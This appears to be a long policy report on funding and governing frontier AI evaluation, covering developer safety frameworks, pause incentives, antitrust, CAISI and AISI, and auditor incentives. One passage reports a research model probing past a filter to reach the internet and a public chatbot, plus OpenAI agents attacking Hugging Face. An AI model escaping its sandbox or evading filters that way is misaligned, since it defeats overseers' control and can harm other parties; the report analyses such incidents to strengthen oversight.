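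When a model reaches one of the critical capability levels in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (third version, September 2025), a corporate governance body must find the model's safety case adequate before general release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a stated use. Google DeepMind extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

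None of the three frameworks guarantees evaluators a set number of days, staff or chips. Anthropic's has the strongest protections for them. Its Responsible Scaling Officer must oversee the allocation of "sufficient resources", and at least 200 employees must see each risk report in full. Staff can report breaches of the policy to an executive who does not answer to that officer, and the trust can demand an outside review. But the same officer and the chief executive propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust.

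All seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders can together dissolve the trust, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over whether to delay a model a couple of months for extra tests, founders and employees could together neutralise the trust's control. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) advised investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

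Evaluators own shares too. According to NPR, Anthropic's 5,300 employees together hold an estimated $232 billion in shares. If that includes the founders, who hold more than $20 billion each, everyone else has about $17 million on average. A finding that delayed a release and lowered the share price by 1% would then cost the average employee about $170,000. Changing whom evaluators report to would not remove the incentive to avoid such findings, though holdings surely vary a great deal and many people at Anthropic joined because they worry about AI.

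A developer could reward people for finding problems by tying their bonuses and promotions to what they find. In 2024, Microsoft similarly tied part of its senior leaders' pay to meeting security milestones. Bonuses of $100,000 a year for each of 100 evaluators would cost $10 million a year, a minor expense. Scoring the findings is harder, because evaluators paid per finding will report trivial problems, and managers who want to launch will understate the severity of serious ones.

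A company could base a team's pay on how its results compare with those of outsiders, because the outsiders' success would set the standard. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal of finding ways around the company's biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for such discoveries. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met the goal, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September, though it judged the comparison itself.

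### Reviews before each stage of use

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (employees use it for practical work) and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move to the next stage. OpenAI relies mostly on isolating and monitoring the model during research, when the company is least sure how it will behave. As the model gains access to real systems, OpenAI relies more on alignment (training the model to behave as intended) and on controls in the surrounding software.

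OpenAI reached this arrangement after several pauses. Immediately after the attack on Hugging Face in July, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. On 7 August it determined that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, at which its framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned run remained on hold, and OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had also shifted resources towards safety.

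Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) explains that the new rules required staff to pause a run if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. A month later, on 20 September, the rules failed in practice. A research model was working on a search exercise that was supposed to be offline. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, it tried to contact a public chatbot and a filter blocked it. It kept probing until it got through, asked the chatbot a simple question about France, and then sent 18 requests for help with its task. An automatic stop did not trigger, and staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert, five times the limit for a serious alert.

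OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, this time for 11 days. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, observed that the first round of upgrades had not been enough. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the November document, traces the escape to a flaw in how DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, was configured. It also describes the remedy, a "Control Room" that can stop a research job's further output within 35 seconds of an order without relying on the job to shut itself down.

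The September failure also shows what a safety case is good for. The one for this run might have gone roughly as follows: the model can't reach the internet; if it does, monitoring will detect it; if monitoring detects it, someone will stop the run in time. If each step fails once in 100 cases and the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

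or once in a million. If one underlying fault can defeat all three, the figure could be as high as one in 100. Reviewers should therefore spend much of their time on what the steps have in common. OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, which would give many safeguards a shared weakness.

OpenAI said its safety case had assumed that there was no live internet access and that monitoring would catch any successful attempt to gain it. Because it had written down the assumption about internet access, it could tell at once which part of the argument had failed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the escape, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, since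 nobody can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only training, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out, so safety cases for staff use or release need other rules.

In its November document, OpenAI concedes that the requirements slow releases, and gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it held back. The document leaves some room for evasion. Under it, the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions but is not required to. A team could also keep calling something research after colleagues have begun to rely on it for ordinary work.

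Anthropic's policy is looser on this point. If the company finds that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. But Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on a review process before internal deployment, so the company appears to do more than its policy requires.

### Why a developer loses ground by acting alone

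Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to hold a new model for four weeks of extra tests. A developer that waits loses c from the delay. If only one of them waits, it also loses s in sales to the other. Each developer that waits makes a disaster less likely, which is worth b to both of them. The table shows what the first developer gains or loses.

| | Second developer waits | Second developer releases |
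|---|---|---|
| First developer waits | 2b − c | b − c − s |
| First developer releases | b + s | 0 |

Whatever the second developer does, the first gains by waiting only if b is greater than c + s. A binding agreement would leave both better off whenever 2b is greater than c. If c is $50 million and s is $210 million, which add up to the $260 million estimated above for a four-week delay, a developer acting alone will wait only if it values the extra safety at more than $260 million, but both would gain from a binding agreement at any value above $25 million. The split between c and s is invented, and s would be smaller for a company whose customers care about safety. After July, OpenAI had an unusually large b because it had just seen its own agents attack another company, and it paused alone. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's August pause with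 Meta's acceleration.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause unilaterally if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose the ability to do safety research. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic would no longer halt work on a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. The policy still allows it to pause. OpenAI has had a milder clause since April 2025, which lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

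The person who led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing partly that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objected that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions, and that flexibility was the new document's fundamental principle. In October, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode included the abandoned commitments in a list of criticisms of the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered with a list of costly decisions that included delaying Mythos, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Both lists can be accurate, since Amodei's is evidence that Anthropic sometimes accepts a cost for safety, and Calvin's complaint is that nothing now obliges it to.

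Anthropic replaced the old promise with conditional ones, which apply when it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match the model, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that *every* competitor with such a model can make that case, but its own precautions don't yet match theirs. In terms of the table, Anthropic is offering to wait if the others do. The offer does not hold if even one competitor is careless, or so secretive that Anthropic can't tell.

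### Antitrust law and a threshold for everyone

Developers could remedy this by agreeing on a common standard. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called in August 2026 for more coordination across the industry on safety standards. But US antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict output, and a joint slowdown could look like such an agreement. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. On that theory, even publicly offering to wait if others wait carries some legal risk. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust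 waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce questioned for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The case against an exemption is that companies could use it to cover deals on prices or customers. Guidance could separate low-risk cooperation, such as sharing test methods and incident reports, from agreements on release dates or the size of training runs. The Justice Department can already tell companies in a business review letter whether it intends to challenge a particular plan, but the letter does not stop lawsuits by private plaintiffs, such as those who brought the September suit.

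Developers don't need to agree with one another if a government sets the rule. Fist, Khan and colleagues propose such a scheme in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The government would first specify thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed one would then have incentives to move resources out of the riskiest research and into making further automation safer, or into spreading the benefits of existing AI. Unlike a permanent floor, this would require no shift of resources until a company crossed a threshold. One of their criteria is that a policy should not systematically disadvantage more cautious developers. They call for preparation now but are unsure whether slowing down would do more good than harm.

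Much would depend on who decides that a company has crossed the threshold. Anthropic defines its threshold as a doubling of the pace of AI progress, with AI's own contribution to research as a plausible main cause. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective scale grows ninefold, and at double the pace it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. Anthropic clarified this definition in April 2026 and revised it again in July, when it admitted that the threshold had proven difficult to put into practice.

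On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. A day earlier, in a document published with Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Anthropic's plans for this level include logging all critical development work, testing its models' alignment systematically and experimenting with stronger security. The policy sets no budget or share of computing power for any of these plans.

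## Government evaluation bodies and public money

Governments can fund evaluation without any agreement among developers. Britain set up AISI in 2023, and the United States followed with the body that became CAISI. Both test leading companies' unreleased models, but Britain gives its institute far more money, and the White House has stopped CAISI from publishing most of its work.

### The case for public provision

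In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that the supplier can't easily withhold from people who haven't paid. AISI's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could take over a simulated company network is close to being one. A hospital can use the finding to strengthen its defences without making it less useful to the next hospital, and neither has to buy it. Private buyers pay for too little of this work for the same reason that developers do, but a government can take everyone's benefit into account and fund the work through taxes.

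Tests stop being useful sooner once they are public, so a public evaluator has reason to publish its results but keep its questions secret. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend keeping test sets under strict access controls. They also want governments and philanthropists to keep funding evaluators outside the developers, including AISI and CAISI, because leading benchmarks often stop being useful within two years.

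A state body can also draw on classified knowledge, for instance about real weapons programmes. But in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo from Oxford, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues warn against overestimating how often evaluators need it. Much biological testing, such as SecureBio's virology test, only measures how well a model explains laboratory methods or troubleshoots an experiment, and nobody needs a security clearance to write such questions. The need for classified knowledge therefore justifies testing by a state body in only a few of the most dangerous subjects.

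Public evaluators also don't need developers' money, whereas a private evaluator that depends on repeat business has a reason to keep its customers happy. But a tax-funded body depends on politicians, who may have their own reasons for wanting a model released or a company embarrassed, and it still needs developers' goodwill wherever no law compels them to cooperate. Governments also accept help in kind. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the British technology trade association techUK, reports that a new government biosecurity initiative, separate from AISI, will receive up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with £165 million in public money.

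### Who should build which test

Thurnherr and colleagues describe four ways to develop an evaluation. A government body can build it alone, which protects secrets and independence but is expensive and does little to help an outside field grow. It can hire experts to work alongside its own staff, which requires more coordination. It can give grants to outsiders, who are freer to experiment and can replicate one another's work, though officials have less control over quality. Finally, developers can build the evaluation themselves, since they have the expertise and access, but they also have the most to gain from making it easy.

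A government choosing who should do this work would first identify who has the skills, clearances, money and model access it requires. From that group, it would then look for whoever is fastest and sufficiently independent. A conflict of interest matters less if a public body could detect a faulty test, so developers can reasonably build tests that outsiders can easily verify.

Thurnherr and colleagues propose that government bodies build tests in-house to find out whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon, when evaluators need deep access to the model. Their reason is that this work combines rare skills, possibly classified information and very high stakes. For uplift studies that use unclassified biology, they propose that governments fund several outside groups and perhaps also require developers to produce tests that others can verify. They propose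 the same for cyber misuse when testers need only a model's ordinary inputs and outputs.

AISI's simulated corporate network doesn't fit this scheme neatly. AISI built it in-house although it concerns cyber misuse, and it takes much more engineering than a set of hostile prompts. Thurnherr and colleagues also concede that building a test and running it are hard to separate, since people who interpret a score often need to know how the test was made. That is a reason for a public body to build at least some of the tests it relies on, even where outsiders could do it more cheaply.

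The European Commission has bought in outside expertise for its AI Office. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help in assessing general-purpose models, divided into lots for subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A regulator can get specialists quickly this way, but it needs enough experts of its own to judge their work.

### CAISI and AISI compared

Neither CAISI nor AISI can compel a developer to do anything. CAISI dates from June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he would "reform" the AI Safety Institute created under President Biden, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. Its main tasks stayed much the same. The table draws on Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, Mint's opinion column *AI oversight*, and the notice *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National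 Security Testing* from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI.

| | CAISI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly money | $10 million from Congress, about $15 million with a loan | about £66 million |
| Staff | less than a third of AISI's | more than three times CAISI's |
| Legal basis | no statute sets out its duties | no direct regulatory powers |
| Access | voluntary agreements with five developers | voluntary; Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 |
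| Publication | officials halted its public reports in June 2026 | still publishes |

AISI's £66 million is about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound. Transformer puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, while Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts it at about eight times. The estimates differ mainly because Transformer includes half of a $10 million federal loan that CAISI is spending over two years. The American economy is about eight times the size of the British one, so relative to the size of its economy, Britain spends roughly 45 to 70 times as much on AISI as the United States spends on CAISI.

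The gap will probably widen. In October 2026 the British government promised AISI another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If AISI spends that over three years, its budget will rise to about £106 million a year. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) defends the wider security package partly by arguing that it will give investors confidence and encourage businesses to adopt AI.

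In the United States, Congress normally passes one law authorising an agency to spend up to a certain amount and another providing the money. For fiscal 2026, it told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI, of which up to $10 million could go through CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the president asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million for fiscal 2027. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* opens with general support for AI research at NIST and other science agencies.

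H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI, which is less than the president requested. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He proposed that figure when the House Science Committee considered the bill in June 2026, then withdrew it. He explained that nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer also cites a procedural rule that barred the committee from going above $20 million. The committee approved the bill unanimously. A broader House bill would give CAISI $300 million over three years, according to Cybersecurity Dive, but its sponsors have lost Democratic support because they also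 want to override many state AI laws.

CAISI has better access to models than one would expect from its budget. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with its predecessor in August 2024, which CAISI later renegotiated, as MeriTalk reported. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let it test models before and after release, including in classified settings, and NIST says developers often supply versions of them with safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other agencies can join the tests and give feedback through a government taskforce. By 5 May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

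Outsiders can't judge how good most of those evaluations were. Transformer found that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had discovered and none that CAISI had. This is some evidence that AISI finds more, as expected given that it has three times the staff. But these documents can include only what the evaluator and developer are willing and allowed to disclose, and CAISI may report its most serious findings in secret.

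### Directors, reports and salaries

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, with which the administration was feuding. The White House removed him once it realised he had worked there, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, left after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. In November CAISI still had no permanent director.

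Most people who know how to test frontier models learned it at a developer. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. A government has good reason to ask whether former employees can judge a company fairly, especially if they still own its shares. Rules on selling shares and staying out of decisions about a former employer would deal with this conflict while still letting CAISI hire from developers.

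In June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the administration carried out a new executive order on AI security, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI kept testing for the government. At least one assessment still came out, a joint one with AISI in July, but it covered a Chinese model, Kimi K3. In November, Associated Press still reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August.

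The order to stop publishing weakens the public-good argument for CAISI. A finding that only officials can read may still help them protect government networks, but a hospital can't use it. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a system could help attackers. AISI publishes how far a model got through AISI's simulated network, but not instructions for the attack.

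Pay is a slower problem. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the House Science Committee that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants to recruit them for "tours of duty", after which they would presumably return to industry. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would let CAISI hire up to 15 experts outside the normal pay rules and pay each as much as the vice president, who earns less than $300,000. All 15 would cost less than $4.5 million a year. Even a $20 million budget could cover more of these hires, and Obernolte proposed lifting the cap before withdrawing that amendment too. But no public salary can match shares like those at Anthropic, which by the earlier estimate average about $17 million per employee. CAISI will have to rely on people who care about the work, and a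 director's dismissal after four days probably makes them harder to recruit.

### Taking part without control

Most countries can't afford their own AISI, and testing jointly with richer partners looks like a cheap alternative. Adan and colleagues examined how much control this gives the richer partners. They narrowed more than 200 candidate sources to 12 African evaluation projects carried out between November 2022 and December 2025. For each project, three researchers separately recorded who decided what to test and how, and who controlled the computing power, data, money and model access. They then judged how independently the African participants could work.

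In four of the projects, outsiders controlled the resources and all or most of the design. Africans led the design of the other eight, but in five of these they did not control the resources an evaluation would need. In the remaining three, they controlled at least some of the resources. Only two projects reached high independence: a speech-recognition study by Sunbird AI in Uganda, and SAfriSenti, a South African project on detecting sentiment in text.

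Neither project needed a large budget. Sunbird's study used about 20 hours on high-end chips, paid for by a foundation grant. The SAfriSenti team had no outside funding and relied on university hardware, some rented computing and volunteers. Hardware was also not the obstacle in one of the least independent projects, a fetal ultrasound study led from Barcelona that ran on a single consumer graphics card. Hospitals in five African countries supplied the scans, but none of them designed the study or carried out the analysis.

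Adan and colleagues found a similar division in three joint exercises that the international network of AI safety institutes ran between November 2024 and July 2025. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. For the July exercise, on AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and its staff co-wrote the report. But the lead institute ran Kenya's tasks and set the scoring method. Automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Kenyan staff were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili but had little control over the scoring tool.

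A participant that can't run the model can't repeat a surprising result or try another way of scoring it. Suppose Kenya's institute found that a model readily wrote convincing scam messages in Kiswahili, and the developer released a new version three months later. To find out whether the problem remained, the institute would need someone to give it access and computing power, or another network exercise that included the same task.

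National wealth doesn't fully explain who gets to run the tests. Canada is wealthy, but like Kenya it has no documented test runs in any of the three exercises, while Australia, France, South Korea and the EU AI Office all ran some. Adan and colleagues worked from public documents, which can't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role. They also admit that their main finding is partly true by definition, since they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. But in the cases they studied, teams that led the design never had more than partial independence unless they also controlled the resources.

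They propose that each participant in a joint exercise should get direct model access and computing power, lead at least one part of the work, and be free to publish separately and keep using the tools afterwards. CAISI meets most of these conditions and helped lead the 2024 pilot. But it has not been free to publish since June 2026, so a well-equipped institute in a rich country can lack control too.

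### Objections to public evaluation bodies

A government could test AI models itself and recover the money from developers through a levy, so that taxpayers don't have to pay to test the products of very rich companies. Thurnherr and colleagues accept that developers should arguably bear most of the cost, but point out that who pays for a test and who carries it out are separate questions.

The sums are also small. CAISI and its predecessor received about $26 million between October 2023 and May 2026, assuming the money arrived evenly through each year. That is less than $650,000 for each of 40 evaluations, because the same money also paid for work on standards. An evaluation at that price is worth buying if its result is worth a fifth of a cent to each American. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent nearly $33 million a day on training, research and its own use of Claude. At that rate,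 it would spend CAISI's annual appropriation in about seven hours and Obernolte's $100 million in about three days.

A stronger version of the objection is that governments give up other work to pay for evaluation. The president's request for fiscal 2027 would raise CAISI's budget by $17 million and cut funding for NIST's laboratories by about $115 million, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. H.R. 9363 relies on those laboratories to develop testing standards with CAISI's help. Public bodies can also be slow and cautious in a field that changes every few months, so Thurnherr and colleagues want governments to support outside evaluators now and, in the long run, mainly oversee them.

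Political control is the more serious worry after CAISI's experience in 2026. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House arrangement had changed again by November, with staff at CAISI (now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence) recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials will alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others answer that working closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and money. AISI's example gives them some support. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister, and AISI still published an unflattering finding about GPT-6 Astra in September.

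H.R. 9363 would put CAISI into law, which Transformer argues would help protect it from political influence. The bill would make CAISI harder to abolish, guarantee its director a place in White House discussions of AI policy, and allow direct reporting to the National Security Council. But the commerce secretary would appoint the director, and the bill would not prevent a dismissal after four days. Publication would remain optional. CAISI could not disclose a developer's information without the developer's consent, and no government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. These restrictions may persuade developers to share more, but they also limit what anyone can do with a bad result. The whole section would expire after five years. A fixed term for the director and a deadline for publishing at least a summary of each evaluation would do more to prevent a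 repeat of 2026.

Critics also complain of duplication. Hindustan Times reported that when the president signed the June order, some officials thought it assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked Associated Press what role government testing plays if developers are setting up their own evaluation systems and hiring outsiders. Two possible answers are that developers can limit what those outsiders see or stop using them, and that a second evaluator often learns something new, as AISI did when its findings on Astra's behaviour differed from OpenAI's.

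Overlapping responsibility is harder to defend than overlapping tests, because developers and the public can't tell whose finding counts. H.R. 9363's clause against unnecessary duplication covers only NIST's other AI work, not the security agencies or the White House. The June order asks developers to submit advanced models voluntarily up to 30 days before giving them to other partners. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, the White House had reportedly finished a framework for these tests by early August but had not said publicly what it contained or when companies would start using it.

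## Paying outside evaluators without letting developers buy the result

Private evaluators do much of the outside testing that governments don't, and in 2026 their income came mainly from donors and developers. A developer that pays for an evaluation can reward a lenient evaluator with more work. Donors have no model to sell, but they can withdraw their funding, and some have stakes in the companies under review. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told CNBC that, without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on large developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour.

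### Who chooses the evaluator and who can stop paying

There are five main ways to pay for outside evaluation.

| Source of money | Who chooses the evaluator | Who can end the arrangement | What an unwelcome finding can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays directly | The developer | The developer | The next contract, plus any other business with the developer |
| Donors | Donors choose whom to fund, and the developer chooses whom to let in | Either of them | Access to unreleased models, or a grant if donors dislike the finding |
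| Voluntary trust that developers fund | Trustees | Trustees, or the developers once the money runs out | Little, until the trust needs more money |
| Compulsory pooled fund | The fund's administrator | The administrator, or the body that licenses evaluators | Little, unless developers get the law changed |
| Fees to a regulator | The regulator, which mostly uses its own staff | The legislature | A harder negotiation over the next round of fees |

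Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own reviewers, which makes experts doubt the reviewers' independence, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The same doubt applies even to reviewers who take no payment.

When developers choose their own evaluators, an evaluator can lose money by reporting honestly. Suppose an evaluator expects $10 million of future work from a developer, and a damaging report would cut its chance of getting that work by 30 percentage points. Honesty then costs it $3 million on average (0.3 × $10 million). Suppose also that a regulator rechecks one report in five and bans any evaluator it catches softening a result, and that a ban costs the evaluator $10 million. Softening a result then costs $2 million on average (0.2 × $10 million), which is $1 million less than honesty. But if somebody else assigns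 the work, without regard to what earlier reports found, honesty costs nothing and even occasional rechecks make softening unprofitable. Most evaluators care about more than money, but a payment scheme shouldn't depend on that.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence that changing these incentives works is a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures emissions and reports to the plant and the regulator. The rules looked strict, since audit teams needed a new certificate every two years and could take on at most 15 plants. An audit firm had to leave a client after three years, and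 the regulator could strike off any firm that filed false reports.

A plant could buy an audit report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. At the lower prices, some auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per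 audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit, often just below it. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Auditors' readings under the old system averaged 0.30 standard deviations below the repeat readings, and the new system raised them by 0.15 to 0.21, closing at least half the gap. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

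Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each change contributed, though they have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. They also raised the money for the central pool themselves, so the experiment didn't test how to collect it from unwilling companies.

Some of this would work less well for AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, enough for random assignment to make a difference. If only one organisation can run a particular biology test, every developer will get that organisation, and it will expect to work with each of them again. Rechecking is also harder, because competent evaluators may disagree about a model's behaviour, as OpenAI and AISI did about Astra, whereas two competent people who sample the same chimney should get similar numbers. A second team could rerun an automated test and compare scores.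 But paying evaluators according to whether a second team agreed with their judgement of a model's danger would be risky, because they might give whatever answer they expected that team to give.

Gujarat's old rules are the more useful warning because they included three safeguards commonly proposed for AI evaluators: certificates, a limit on consecutive years and the threat of being struck off. More than a quarter of audits still gave false assurance, because the plant chose and paid the auditor.

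### Lessons from ratings, audits, drug reviews and Meta's trust

Credit ratings had the same flaw before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate the securities they were selling, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*). Investors relied on top ratings for securities backed by risky mortgages until house prices fell.

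Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that connect inaccurate ratings to commercial interests. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams at one agency. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the difference between the teams predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that issuers paid and one that investors paid. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

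Credit rating agencies are a good comparison for AI evaluators because in both markets a few evaluators depend on a few large repeat customers. But a bank needed a rating to sell its securities to many investors, while most developers can still release a model without an outside evaluation. As laws begin to require one, developers will have more reason to shop around for a favorable result. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to agree to charge up front. An AI evaluator could also insist on upfront payment, which would protect its fee for the current job, but it could still lose future work by reporting an unfavorable result.

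*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recalls that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from the company it was supposed to check and overlooked signs of fraud. After this and other accounting scandals, Congress passed a law in 2002 that restricted the other services auditors could sell to their audit clients and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to supervise auditors. Public companies and broker-dealers must pay the board's fees, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees its budget.

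This is a good precedent for collecting money, but the fees pay for supervising auditors, not for the audits themselves. Each company still chooses and pays its own auditor. Congress declined to require companies to change auditors regularly, though three former chairmen of the commission had testified in favour. The board also collects from so many companies that it doesn't depend on any one of them, whereas a single AI developer might supply half of a fund.

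Drug companies have less choice, because they can't take an application to a friendlier agency than the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since 1992 they have paid fees towards the cost of its reviews, and the fees came with target dates for decisions. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001. But in 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that drugs approved in the two months before a target date were more likely than others to leave the market later for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed their data.

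An AI regulator that depended on developers' fees would face the same pressure to commit to deadlines, probably weeks rather than months away. Fees would enlarge CAISI's budget but wouldn't lift its limits on pay.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order an outside review of a financial firm, appoint the reviewer itself and make the firm pay. A similar power would suit investigations of AI incidents. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI decided which week METR and Redwood Research would examine. A regulator with this power could have set a longer period and charged OpenAI for the review.

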